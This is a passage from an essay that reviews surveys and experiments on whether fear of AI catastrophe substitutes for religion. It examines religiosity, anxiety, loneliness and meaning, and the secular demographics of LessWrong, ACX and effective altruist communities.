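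Experiments offer some evidence of the same openness. *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes eight experiments by Karataş and Cutright. Thinking about God made participants more willing to accept an AI system's recommendations of films, financial products, dental treatments and romantic partners. Cutright started from the idea that people often see both religion and AI as diminishing the role of humans. A 2024 reply in the journal that published the experiments questioned the finding, so the evidence is weaker than eight experiments might suggest.

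These results do not show that religious people think AI is safe. A person can ask a chatbot for advice every day and still believe that a later system might kill everyone, as some AI developers do. But the results do make it harder to argue that believers fear AI because they see it as a rival to God.

### Worry about superintelligence

One survey came closer to measuring fear of catastrophe by asking about superintelligence. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes how 403 Americans rated 16 concerns about AI for the website Clearer Thinking in October 2025, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The survey defined superintelligence as AI that far surpasses human abilities and gains the power to shape civilisation, potentially in harmful ways. About half the participants also read a longer description warning that losing control of such a system could end all life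 on earth. Superintelligence ranked thirteenth of the 16 concerns, well below misinformation and scams.

People who were more spiritual worried more about superintelligence (correlation 0.20, confidence interval 0.10 to 0.30), but spirituality accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in this worry. Travis M. listed only correlations that were statistically significant and stronger than 0.15. Religiosity had no listed correlation with worry about superintelligence, but it did with concern about human relationships with AI (0.19) and about the suffering of AI systems (0.16). Neither trait had a listed correlation with concern about ceding more and more control to AI, although a permanent loss of control is one form of AI existential risk.

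Spiritual people may worry more about AI in general, not just about superintelligence. Spirituality correlated even more strongly, at 0.25, with concern about autonomous weapons. People who were more concerned about one of the 16 issues also tended to be more concerned about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48 between any two concerns.

When Travis M. analysed spirituality together with religiosity, age, gender, education, politics and other traits, spirituality predicted overall concern and religiosity did not. The analysis compares more and less religious people who are equally spiritual. Because many people are both religious and spiritual, it doesn't show whether churchgoers as a group are more worried than atheists. All the traits together explained only 8 percent of the differences in overall concern.

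The result for spirituality could matter to the substitution hypothesis because some people call themselves spiritual after leaving a church, and they might still be looking for what religion used to give them. The survey's results do not separate these people from those who are both spiritual and devout. Travis M. suggests another explanation, that spiritual people are more inclined to think about moral or existential questions. That inclination could interest someone in both AI risk and prayer or meditation, without one replacing the other.

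Differences in knowledge probably did not hide a greater fear of AI among secular people in this sample. Secular people might know more about computing, which might make them calmer or more afraid, but participants' ratings of their own knowledge were unrelated to their concern. The longer descriptions raised average concern by only 0.14 points, which could easily be chance. However, only ten participants considered themselves experts, so the survey provides almost no evidence about people who work on AI.

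### Whether AI is good or bad for humanity

Survey questions about AI's threat to humanity are closer to existential risk than questions about scams or jobs. In 2023, soon after ChatGPT made AI a popular subject, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that evangelical Christians were among the Americans most worried about the danger AI posed to humanity. This is the opposite of what the prevalence claim predicts, but the poll is more than three years old and opinions may have changed.

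The World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs, provides newer and much broader evidence. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries, where interviews began in 2024 or 2025. Asked whether AI was good or bad for humanity, 57.4 percent of those who chose one or the other said it was good.

Flanders and Nungsari sorted people into eleven groups by their values and social position, without using their opinions about AI, and then compared those opinions. The most favourable group was secular, with 62.2 percent calling AI good for humanity, and the least favourable was religious, with 49.1 percent. But in three other religious groups the share was between 60 and 61 percent, while in a highly secular and cosmopolitan group it was only 54.1 percent. Group membership accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation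 in opinions about AI. By far the best predictor of those opinions was whether someone thought that science and technology make the world better.

Comparisons between countries are equally unclear. Flanders and Nungsari grouped Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco as religious and traditional. In those countries, an average of 65.7 percent of people with an opinion thought AI was good for humanity. The average was 61.0 percent in ten more secular countries, including Japan, Sweden and the United States. Some of that gap may come from who answered, because about 17 percent of people in the religious countries had never heard of AI, compared with about 6 percent in the secular ones.

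Within the secular countries, people who were more distant from religious authority and traditional family duties had a more favorable view of AI, even after controlling for their other values. The four religious countries showed the opposite pattern, but it was too weak to be sure of. This gives some support, in countries like the United States, to the optimistic half of the prevalence claim, that secular people expect more good from AI. It is weak evidence of a link with AI utopian belief, because a person who expects better cancer screening would give the same answer as one who expects to live forever. The answer "bad for humanity" is just as broad, and could mean unemployment or extinction.

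People's occupations could also explain part of the difference between secular and religious opinion. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 about AI that might have experiences of its own, such as pleasure or pain. Forty-one percent of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems, compared with 17 percent of the researchers.

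If people who work in computing are less religious than average, their confidence in AI would make secular people as a whole look more relaxed about it, regardless of any effect of religion itself. The size of the gap is uncertain because only 6.2 percent of the invited researchers took part. The questions also concerned AI that can feel rather than AI that might kill people.

### Beliefs about the end of the world

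The most detailed study of religion and catastrophe, *End of world beliefs are common* (2026), covered the end of the world in general, with AI as only one part. Billet, White and colleagues developed a questionnaire, the End of World Beliefs Scale, through six pilot studies of 2,079 people in Canada and the United States. They then gave it to 1,409 American adults in a preregistered survey.

Earlier researchers had mostly asked only whether people thought the end was near. The new scale measures five beliefs separately:

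- **Closeness:** how soon the end will come.
- **Human causes:** whether people's actions will bring it about.
- **Divine causes:** whether God or another supernatural force will bring it about.
- **Personal control:** how much influence a person feels they have over it.
- **Emotional value:** whether the end will ultimately be good or bad.

The scale does not define "the end". Billet told DW, for *American apocalypse* (2026), that some people mean human extinction, others the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and others the destruction of the planet.

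The main survey included Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people. Nearly a third of participants believed that the world would end in their lifetime. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that nonreligious people thought the end was further off than the religious groups did. They also attributed very little of it to divine forces and did not see it as good. Evangelicals and Muslims attributed it strongly to divine forces and tended to see it as a necessary step towards something better. Most people of every background agreed that humans would play a part in the fate of the species. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* adds that these beliefs generally weakened with age, except among evangelicals and Muslims, whose beliefs stayed the same or grew stronger.

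If people had a general need for an apocalypse, those without religion should expect a secular one about as soon as believers expect theirs. Billet and colleagues did not find this. But a survey question about the end of the world may favour religions that already teach an answer. Secular people who expect the end could still be more likely than religious people to think AI will cause it.

In the second half of the survey, the researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five kinds of risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. The technological category included unregulated AI, though DW also lists disinformation under it. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of its harm they could tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget.

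The researchers randomly assigned participants a danger to consider, so they could fairly compare responses to AI with responses to nuclear war, for example. But religious and secular participants may still have differed in ways other than their beliefs. If the five groups were of equal size, about 280 people considered technology, or fewer than 50 from each religious background on average. That is too few for a precise comparison of religious and secular fear of AI, even if everyone had thought only of AI when they answered.

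Across the five kinds of risk, people who thought the end was near rated the danger as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures, although earlier research had suggested that such people care less about the future. Those who expected humans to cause the end also saw greater risk, and those who felt some personal control over the end were more willing to accept drastic government action. Those who expected God to cause the end were less willing to support extreme measures. Petrova reports that the beliefs still predicted people's responses after the researchers controlled for neuroticism, political conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism. The team tested these relationships only in the United States, although UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* notes that Canadians think about the end in similar ways.

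These results suggest why religiosity has small and inconsistent relationships with fear of AI. One religion can teach beliefs with opposite effects, and a single religiosity score combines them. For example, an evangelical who expects the world to end soon may take a warning about AI seriously, but may also think that preventing the end is not a job for governments.

Billet has also suggested that beliefs about the end of the world help people cope, which would support a version of the relief claim. He told DW that people can tolerate threats that distress others if they think their own actions matter in the apocalypse and expect a utopia to follow. The survey offers some support, because people who saw the end as good reported a high tolerance for risk. But they were also more willing to support extreme measures against the same risks, which the researchers found puzzling. Support for measures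 such as martial law is hard to explain if these people are at peace with the danger.

People who say they could tolerate a disaster are not necessarily less afraid of it. Billet and colleagues also questioned people only once, so it may be that calm people find a hopeful ending easier to believe in.

Even if Billet is right, his suggestion barely supports the claim that secular people take comfort in AI existential risk. The comfort he describes depends partly on expecting something good after the end, and nonreligious people did not expect that. His suggestion fits belief in AI utopia better, especially among people who think they are personally helping to build a better world.

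### What is left of the prediction

In the countries where researchers have compared religious and secular people, the two groups differ little in how uneasy they feel about AI or how threatening they find it. When there is a difference, religious people are usually the more worried. If people who have kept their religion worry at least as much as secular people, losing religion can't be a major cause of the public's worry about AI.

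None of the researchers asked people for a p(doom), so these studies don't show whether religious or secular people think AI is more likely to cause extinction. Secular people could be less uneasy about AI and still think extinction more likely. A programmer might enjoy using AI every day and give extinction a ten percent chance, while a devout neighbour hates chatbots and trusts God to keep humanity alive. To find out whether such cases are typical, a survey would have to ask a national sample for their p(doom) and their religion, including the one they grew up with.

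Defenders of the hypothesis can also reply that it was only ever about the small circles of people devoted to AI risk, who are too few to affect a survey of the general public much. That is fair, but it gives up the claim that losing religion generally leads people to fear AI. Tens of millions of Americans have no religion, and very few of them have organised their lives around AI. If the need for a substitute for religion is common, defenders have to explain why AI attracts so few of the people who should need one.

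## Surveys of anxiety, loneliness and meaning among people who fear AI

Whether people are religious may be a poor guide to whether they need a substitute for religion, since churchgoers can be lonely and atheists can be content. A defender of the substitution hypothesis could therefore look for unmet needs directly. The motive claim predicts that people who are anxious or lonely, or who lack meaning in their lives, will fear AI more than other people do. Survey results mostly fit this prediction, but few surveys included questions about catastrophe, and general unhappiness could explain most of the results.

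### Personality and loneliness

In *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) surveyed 402 Americans in June 2023. Half of them, selected at random, had just talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I worry that AI is very bad" and "I worry that AI will take over the world", and completed questionnaires on personality, loneliness, self-esteem and social skills. Most disagreed with the pessimistic statements, as Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*.

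People who were lonelier or more neurotic (prone to anxiety, sadness or anger) had less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. Views were more favourable among people who were agreeable, were comfortable with technology, or had better "social health", meaning they felt sociable, socially competent and good about themselves.

These results fit the motive claim, but respondents did not give probabilities, so the survey did not measure p(doom) in the usual sense. Both gloomy statements begin with "I worry", and neurotic people worry more about most things, so some of the link with neuroticism may come from the wording. A calm person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent might disagree with both statements.

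Loneliness and neuroticism may also largely overlap. *Contributions of loneliness to cognitive impairment and dementia in older adults*, a review of research on ageing, names neuroticism as a primary personality trait associated with loneliness. Lemay, Cutri and colleagues (2025) note in *The Role of World Beliefs in Loneliness* that lonely people also tend to see the world in general more negatively. If lonely people view AI negatively for the same reason they view other people negatively, their opinion of AI needs no separate explanation.

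Loneliness would matter more to the substitution hypothesis if fear of AI brought people company, as joining a campaign against dangerous AI might. A lonely person who worries about AI at home makes no friends that way, and nothing in Guingrich and Graziano's results suggests that their participants belonged to such a campaign.

The data also date from June 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for only seven months, and a fear that was unusual then may be common now. Later surveys have asked different questions but have still linked neuroticism to negative views of AI. In *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education*, a 2026 survey of Chinese medical students, more neurotic students worried more about AI's risks to data privacy, while more agreeable students worried less that it would make medicine less humane. *Nursing Students' Personality Traits and Their Attitude toward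 Artificial Intelligence* found more negative attitudes among neurotic students in Saudi Arabia. Worrying about data privacy isn't plausibly a substitute for religion. If neuroticism predicts both that worry and the fear of an AI takeover, its link to the fear of a takeover doesn't show that this fear meets a religious need.

There is also some evidence about more specific needs. *Attitudes towards AI*, a 2024 study of personality, cites earlier work in which people with attachment anxiety, a fear that those close to them will reject or abandon them, had more negative attitudes to AI. *From Locus of Control to Fear* reports a July 2023 survey that asked 1,849 mostly young adults in four Arab countries whether they thought their own actions or outside forces determined what happened to them. Neither belief was directly related to fear of robots and AI, although according to compensatory control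 theory such beliefs should matter a good deal.

Difficulty tolerating uncertainty did go with fear of AI. People who believed that outside forces were in control were more likely to feel paralysed by uncertainty, and people who felt paralysed were more afraid of AI. Those who believed in their own control felt less paralysed, which went with less fear of AI, but worried more about the future, which went with more. The study measured fear of AI, not confidence in a forecast, so it does not test whether people who hate uncertainty welcome a definite forecast, even a terrible one, as a defender of the theory could argue. Such people also have an obvious reason to fear a technology whose effects nobody can predict.

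### The singularity and p(doom)

Two American surveys asked more directly about the long-term future. In *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) questioned 159 people about the singularity. Seven items measured fear of it, including concern that AI would "become uncontrollable" and fear for future generations. The average score was 3.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly on the fearful side.

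People who feared the singularity more had less favourable attitudes to AI, but the correlation was only −0.30. Many people evidently like today's AI but fear what may follow, or dislike AI for reasons unrelated to the singularity. A study of general attitudes to AI, such as the one of nursing students, is therefore a poor substitute for a study of fear of catastrophe.

People who feared the singularity more also tended to expect less benefit from it, such as new jobs (a correlation of −0.28). The correlation might have been positive if people drawn to the subject typically both feared catastrophe and hoped a benevolent AI would rescue them. However, the items did not mention immortality, and a small group holding both beliefs would hardly affect the overall correlation.

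Coelho and colleagues did not measure loneliness, anxiety or meaning in life. In one item, they asked whether the singularity would increase loneliness, but participants could predict that without being lonely themselves. Religious participants expected somewhat worse consequences from the singularity, which is consistent with the surveys of religion and AI. The study helps show what fear of superintelligence consists of, but it can't show whether people who are lonely, anxious or lacking meaning are more prone to it.

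The other survey, reported in *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (Ovi, Fierro and Smith, 2025), did ask for probabilities. In September 2024, 664 students at the Colorado School of Mines, an engineering university, gave their p(doom), the probability they assigned to doom from AI. The average was 46.7 percent, but answers clustered around 21 and 61 percent. The question defined doom only as "catastrophic outcomes", which could include mass unemployment, so these numbers are not estimates of the risk of extinction.

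The students' p(doom) was significantly related to their socioeconomic status, but not to their department, gender or level of degree. Students who placed themselves higher on a ladder of social standing tended to give lower estimates. A defender of the motive claim could see low status as an unmet need. But a student with less money and fewer connections also has more to lose if AI takes entry-level jobs, and may be making a reasonable judgement about that.

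The gender result is weak evidence against temperament as the main cause of a high p(doom). Women score higher on neuroticism than men on average, and in Coelho and colleagues' survey they were more afraid of the singularity. If an anxious temperament strongly raised people's estimates, female students should have given higher estimates than male students, but they did not. Anxiety may affect how people feel about a catastrophe more than how likely they think it is. This test is only indirect, because Ovi and colleagues did not measure anxiety, and women who choose an engineering university may differ from women in general.

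### Existential anxiety

Existential anxiety is distress about death, meaninglessness and isolation, and it is closer than neuroticism to the needs that religion supposedly meets. In a master's thesis at Başkent University in Ankara, *The Interplay Between AI Exposure, Attitudes Towards AI, AI Anxiety*, Ermut (2024) measured existential anxiety in 323 adults recruited through social media. The participants also completed a scale of general attitudes to AI and a scale of AI anxiety, which covers learning to use AI, losing jobs to it, its wider social dangers and humanlike machines.

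People with more existential concerns tended to be more anxious about AI, with a correlation of 0.23, which means that either measure accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. But existential concerns had almost no correlation with general attitudes to AI (0.02), even though people who were more anxious about AI tended to have much less favourable attitudes to it (−0.68).

Ermut expected people with positive attitudes toward AI to have fewer existential concerns, because AI can seem to threaten meaning, autonomy and human connection. The near-zero correlation counts against this. It also doesn't help the substitution hypothesis, which concerns what people believe about AI and not just how nervous it makes them. The simplest explanation is that generally anxious people report more anxiety whether the question is about death or machines. Ermut did not measure general anxiety,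 so could not test this explanation.

AI developers averaged 46.8 on the AI anxiety scale, which runs from 16 to 80, and people who did not use AI averaged 46.4. The two groups' existential concerns were also almost identical. However, only 38 participants were developers, and about 70 percent of the whole sample were women.

A survey from Saudi Arabia reported much higher figures. In *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) questioned 300 people in the second half of 2023 and concluded that 96 percent feared death and 92.7 percent were anxious about meaninglessness in connection with AI. They warned of a "potential psychological pandemic".

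The questionnaire does not support that conclusion. Alkhalifah and colleagues took 13 existing yes-or-no statements about existential anxiety and added the words "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" to the start of each. A participant might have to say whether, in terms of recent AI development, they often felt anxious because of feelings of guilt. Alkhalifah and colleagues interpreted agreement as guilt over possible AI catastrophes, but the statement does not mention a catastrophe.

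The best evidence that participants ignored the added words comes from the 143 who had not heard of recent AI such as ChatGPT. They scored 8.62 out of 13 on average, while those who had tried ChatGPT scored 8.65. AI can't have caused much of this anxiety if people who hadn't heard of its recent development were just as anxious.

Some answers are also hard to believe. More than 80 percent of participants answered "no" to "I know life has meaning", which suggests confusion about the question or a mistake in the data. The article puts the number of employed participants at 193 in the text but 97 in the table. One result involves AI directly. People who strongly disagreed that AI might soon replace them at work had much lower existential anxiety scores (5.85) than people who strongly agreed (9.35). But only 26 people strongly disagreed, and the question was about jobs.

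### A need for meaning or general distress

No published study appears to measure presence of meaning or search for meaning alongside belief in AI catastrophe. This is a serious gap because the need for meaning is central to the claim that such belief replaces religion.

The nearest thing to such a study is a German survey from January 2025, reported in *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* (Hajek, Zwar and colleagues, 2025). Its 3,270 adult respondents matched the population in age, sex and home state. The researchers measured ikigai, a Japanese concept that mainly refers to meaning or purpose in life. People with less ikigai tended to be more anxious about AI, with a correlation of −0.21. AI anxiety correlated more strongly with symptoms of depression (0.32) and general anxiety (0.34).

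The AI anxiety scale mostly measures everyday worries. Eight of its 21 items concern learning about AI or keeping up with it, including a fear of reading the instructions. Others are about laziness, lost jobs and eerie robots. Two are closer to existential risk: one is about AI getting out of control and malfunctioning, and the other is about robots becoming independent. None of the 21 is about extinction, so someone who never thinks about catastrophe could still have a high total score.

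Lack of meaning may add very little to the effect of general distress, because depressed people usually find life less meaningful. If depression and ikigai correlated at −0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, the correlation between ikigai and AI anxiety would shrink from −0.21 to about −0.06 among equally depressed people. To support the substitution hypothesis, lack of meaning would have to predict belief in AI catastrophe among people with the same levels of anxiety and depression.

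Even with a scale for search for meaning, a survey could find that people who fear AI are searching for meaning simply because fear and searching are both common among anxious people. According to *Anxiety and Depression in a Non-Clinical Sample of Young Polish Adults*, anxious people may look for meaning to cope with stress. Asking about other dangers would also help. In the Clearer Thinking survey, people who worried about one AI issue tended to worry about the rest. If lack of meaning predicts fear of nuclear war or crime as well as it predicts fear of AI, there is nothing specially religious about fear of AI.

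### Distress as cause or consequence

Every correlation in these surveys has at least two possible explanations. Distress may lead to fear of AI, because an anxious person notices threats, finds warnings about AI more convincing and remembers them. Or fear of AI may cause the distress.

Both readings are plausible for anxiety. *an appeal to people who are smarter than me please help me*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, describes hours spent searching articles for a statement that most experts did not expect the worst. The writer was looking for reasons to stop believing in the danger, so the belief probably wasn't a comfort. One account can't show how common this is. For neuroticism the first reading is more likely, because personality usually changes slowly and most people had theirs long before they heard of AI risk.

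Some studies assume a direction of cause between people's feelings and their beliefs about AI. In *Suspicious of AI?*, a study of conspiracy beliefs, participants rated how powerless they felt "because of AI", so people who already felt powerless for other reasons would have had trouble saying so. Coelho and colleagues assumed the opposite direction in their statistical model, in which fear of the singularity shapes the consequences people expect from it. The same correlations could arise if people first expected bad consequences and then became afraid.

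Jo's review of the research, *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (2026), found limited evidence of causal links between AI anxiety and psychiatric symptoms. Jo regards AI anxiety as a source of stress that can worsen existing vulnerabilities, so a patient's existing distress may both contribute to the anxiety and be worsened by it. The review lists fear of a catastrophic future as one of five kinds of AI anxiety, and attributes it partly to a habit of expecting the worst and partly to news coverage and experts' warnings.

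### Can a belief that comes with anxiety bring relief?

The surveys found that people who fear AI tend to be more anxious and depressed than others and to have less sense of purpose. This fits poorly with the relief claim, according to which believing in AI catastrophe makes people feel better. The fear may cause the distress, which would be the opposite of relief, or the distress may cause the fear, in which case the fear has at least not removed it.

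People who believe in AI catastrophe might be even more anxious without that belief. People who take painkillers are usually in more pain than people who don't, even though the pills work. Similarly, attaching a vague dread to a definite danger might make a deeply anxious person feel slightly better. A survey that questions people only once can't rule this out.

But these surveys contain no evidence for that reply. For the reply to hold, people's distress would have to fall after they adopted the belief, or fall more than that of equally distressed people who did not adopt it. The belief would also have to relieve more distress than it adds, because it gives an anxious person another thing to fear.

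Jo, by contrast, recommends helping patients recover a sense of control and meaning, which implies that fear of AI tends to take these away. But patients are a biased sample, since anyone who found the belief comforting would have no reason to see a psychiatrist about it.

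## The religion and psychology of people committed to the idea of AI risk

Critics who call AI risk a substitute religion usually mean a few overlapping communities whose members have discussed the danger for years, rather than the general public. Much of the debate has taken place on LessWrong, an online forum about clear reasoning that Yudkowsky helped to found. Many of the same people read Astral Codex Ten (ACX), a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Effective altruists overlap with both groups of readers. In a 2023 survey of LessWrong readers, 63 percent of respondents considered themselves effective altruists at least to some extent, and 68 percent felt they belonged to the ACX community.

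People in all three groups are much less religious than average, as the substitution hypothesis predicts. It is harder to tell whether they became interested in AI because they had no religion.

### How secular they are

In *2011 Survey Results*, 92 percent of 1,090 LessWrong readers were atheists or agnostics, and 39 called themselves theists. The share of atheists and agnostics was 91 percent in *2022 Survey Results*, though only 186 people replied, and 91 percent again in 2023, when 558 people took part.

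The other groups are a little more religiously mixed. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, an analysis by the organiser of recent LessWrong surveys, found that 77 percent of ACX readers were atheists or agnostics in early 2025 and about 20 percent were theists of some kind. The organiser relied heavily on AI for the analysis and told readers to be suspicious of it. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) counted 5,975 responses to the underlying survey. Sleegers and Moss, in *EA Survey 2022*, reported that 79.8 percent of effective altruists were "atheist, agnostic or non-religious", a slightly broader category.

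| Group and year | Responses | Atheist or agnostic | Grew up in a theist family |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong readers, 2011 | 1,090 | 92% | 60% |
| LessWrong readers, 2022 | 186 | 91% | 55% |
| LessWrong readers, 2023 | 558 | 91% | 60% |
| ACX readers, 2025 | 5,975 | 77% | no comparable figure |
| Effective altruists, 2022 | 3,567 | 80% (includes "non-religious") | no comparable figure |
| Readers of a transhumanist website | 167 | 71% | no comparable figure |

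The last row shows the poll that First Things used to argue that transhumanism is a religion for atheists. The transhumanists polled were, if anything, less secular than LessWrong readers, but the poll was so small that their difference from ACX readers could be due to chance.

Many people in these groups do not fear an AI catastrophe. In the 2025 survey, 43 percent of ACX readers were somewhat or extremely worried about existential risk from AI, 22 percent were neutral and 35 percent had little or no worry. Since 77 percent were atheist or agnostic, at least 34 percent must have been nonreligious and not worried, even if every worried reader was nonreligious. These readers have not adopted the belief, although they follow a blog that often discusses AI.

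The history of LessWrong also suggests that irreligion is an incomplete explanation. Readers were as secular in 2011 as in 2023, but in the 2011 survey 17.8 percent named an engineered pandemic as the threat to humanity they feared most, and 16.5 percent named AI. By 2023 the survey's organisers took it for granted that AI had come to dominate the forum over the previous three years. Lack of religion may have made readers receptive all along, but it can't explain why their attention shifted when it did, for which progress in AI is a more obvious reason.

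Among effective altruists, irreligion and concern about AI moved in opposite directions. The share who were atheist, agnostic or non-religious fell from 87 percent in 2015, according to *EA Survey 2017 Series* (2017), to 80 percent in 2022, while their average rating of AI risk as a cause rose steadily between 2015 and 2020. New members could have produced both trends, so the figures do not show that anyone became both more religious and more worried. Comparing religious and nonreligious members directly would be more informative. Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, describes a 2024 survey in which about 1,850 people rated causes and the researchers related the ratings to engagement and demographics, but they left religion out of that year's questionnaire for lack of space.

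### Losing a faith or never having one

If AI risk fills a "dark hole" left by religion, it matters whether these people ever had a religion. The LessWrong surveys provide a partial answer because they collected information about the family each person grew up in.

Of the 539 people who answered that question in 2023, 132 came from committed theist families and 193 from lukewarm ones, together 60 percent. Another 32 percent grew up in atheist or agnostic families. Only 48 people in the whole survey still believed in some kind of god, including deists and pantheists. Even if all 48 came from theist families, about 277 people, or half the sample, had grown up in a theist family and become atheist or agnostic. By the same reasoning, at least 84 people, or roughly one in six, had done so after growing up in a committed theist family.

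Many LessWrong members could in principle be replacing a lost faith, but a third grew up without religion. The hypothesis applies to them only if people can need a substitute for something they never had. Members from mildly religious families are harder to classify, since a child who went to church twice a year may have had little faith to lose.

ACX readers seem to have similar histories. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* reports that 66 percent of readers had a Christian background and 11 percent a Jewish one, while 79 percent of American adults grew up Christian and 1 percent Jewish. The two groups differ far more in their current beliefs than in their religious backgrounds. However, the readers' answers may not describe their own childhoods. A similar LessWrong question asked about the last time the respondent's family practised any religion, which could have been generations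 ago. Only 8 percent of LessWrong respondents in 2023 said their families had not been religious in living memory, although 32 percent had grown up in atheist or agnostic homes.

People could also have lost their faith long before they heard about AI risk. Someone who stopped believing in God at 14 and first worried about AI at 30 would have gone 16 years without AI risk as a substitute for religion. The ways people found LessWrong suggest that many were already atheists. In 2011, 134 people named the blog that had referred them, and 18 of them named Common Sense Atheism, far more than named any other. A blog for atheists would send atheists to LessWrong whether or not they lacked something religion provides. By 2023 the largest source of readers, at 28.5 percent, was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's novel about a Harry who applies the scientific method to magic.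 The novel would also attract secular people for reasons that have little to do with fear of death or AI.

One analysis comes close to testing whether a religious upbringing leads to stronger commitment. In the discussion below *2011 Survey Results*, a reader analysed the answers of 822 respondents and scored each one's strength of membership by combining their time in the community, how many of Yudkowsky's core essays they had read, and their "karma", the points that other users award for good posts. Stronger members thought a catastrophe killing more than 90 percent of humanity before 2100 was more likely, and they more often named AI as the greatest risk. They were also more likely to be atheists, but no more likely to come from religious families.

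This counts against the idea that people who have lost a religion become especially committed to AI risk. The evidence is modest because strength of membership is not the same as p(doom), and the analyst counted only fairly clear differences (p < 0.01, meaning chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time). The analysis also covered only people who already read LessWrong, so the analyst would have found the same result if losing a faith brought people to the forum but did not affect how involved they became.

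Anyone could test the hypothesis more directly with Alexander's survey of ACX readers, which asked about both religious background and existential risk from AI. He published the answers of the roughly 5,500 readers who agreed to share them. The hypothesis would gain some support if readers from religious families worried more about AI than equally secular readers of the same age and occupation from nonreligious families. The comparison would be better if the survey asked about people's own childhood beliefs and the age at which they gave them up.

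### Who to compare them with

These groups look far more secular than Americans in general. In the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American adults, 27 percent had no religion in 2024. A 2025 survey of 40,000 Americans by the research institute PRRI found 28 percent (PRRI, 2026).

But the average American is a poor comparison for an ACX reader. About 88 percent of ACX readers are men, compared with 45 percent of the General Social Survey's sample. Their average age is 38 rather than 50, and half have a graduate or professional degree, compared with 14 percent of Americans. LessWrong readers are younger still, with a median age of 29 in 2023, and more than half worked in computing or studied it. About half lived outside the United States, many in countries such as Germany and Britain where religion is weaker. Each of these differences would make a group more secular even if nobody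 in it had heard of AI risk.

Scientists are a better comparison, and they are also much less religious than the public. In a 2009 survey by the Pew Research Center, 48 percent of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science had no religious affiliation, compared with 17 percent of the public. The share is well above 48 percent among effective altruists and ACX readers, but Americans have become less religious since 2009, so scientists may have too.

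The gap disappears among the most eminent scientists. For *Leading scientists still reject God*, Larson and Witham (1998) surveyed members of the US National Academy of Sciences, about half of whom replied. Seven percent believed in a personal God, 72 percent disbelieved, and 21 percent were agnostic or doubtful. The 93 percent without this belief is close to LessWrong's 92 percent in 2011, though the question did not cover belief in a god who does not answer prayers, which some of the scientists may have held. These scientists did not become secular by replacing religion with faith in superintelligence. An unusually secular group of scientifically minded people therefore needs no special explanation, and the fact that AI risk communities are secular is weak evidence of substitution.

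The ideal comparison group would be people who closely resemble LessWrong readers but have never come across the site's arguments, such as programmers in their twenties with the same degrees from the same countries. If these programmers were just as secular, LessWrong readers' lack of religion would reflect the population they come from. A large difference would need another explanation, and psychological need would be only one possibility.

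Another possible explanation is exposure. In the discussion of the 2022 survey, Moss pointed out that about twice as many Democrats as Republicans had heard of effective altruism, which could explain some of its left-wing slant. Something similar may be true of religion, since people usually hear about such movements from friends, universities and blogs, and religious people may have fewer friends who belong. Another participant argued that a group can stay lopsided without anyone discriminating, because people like to join groups with others like themselves. A Christian who worries about AI might visit a meeting, find nobody else who goes to church, and not return. A survey of members would miss this person, even if their p(doom) were as high as any member's.

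### Personality, company and hope

The available surveys have mostly not measured whether committed believers are unusually anxious, lonely or short of meaning. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) describes the demographics and personality of about 375 effective altruists and researchers who try to make AI systems do what people intend. Broad personality traits can suggest how easily someone becomes upset or how curious they are, but they can't show whether someone fears death or is searching for meaning, which are the needs at issue.

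AE Studio's results on what members believed about each other may be more relevant. The effective altruists in its sample, nearly all of them highly engaged, were less committed than expected to longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future (for example from AI) is among the most important things people can do now. Yet they predicted that the community's support for longtermism would be closer to the strong support that a larger survey had found among engaged members in 2020. People who overestimate how much their friends believe something may feel pressure to agree, so part of a member's stated concern about AI could be conformity to a norm that is weaker than they think.

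Most LessWrong readers get little community from the movement, although Geraci argued that such movements supply both community and transcendence. In 2023, 60 percent had never been to a LessWrong meetup and only 14 percent went regularly. Fewer than one in five had attended a Secular Solstice, a midwinter ceremony for people without religion that is the community's closest equivalent to a church service. Almost three quarters did not see other members in person in their everyday lives.

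A minority were much more involved. When the survey asked people to name the most important community in their lives, 33 named the rationalists (the usual name for the people around LessWrong), 16 named effective altruism and five named AI safety, while 40 named their family and five a church. The organiser, who had thought of AI safety as a profession, was surprised to see it on the list. For the 54 people in the first three groups, the movement may well do some of what a congregation does for others. Some respondents wrote that the best thing about LessWrong was finding people like themselves, and one complained of not being able to work out how to meet them. But a chess club can also relieve loneliness, and people who like a forum's company don't necessarily believe its forecasts because of that company.

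LessWrong members are aware of the comparison with religion. In *2022 Survey Results*, 10 percent of respondents agreed that LessWrong was a cult and 27 percent answered "maybe". The question came right after two about hooded strangers offering to share the secrets of the universe, so it is hard to know how many were joking.

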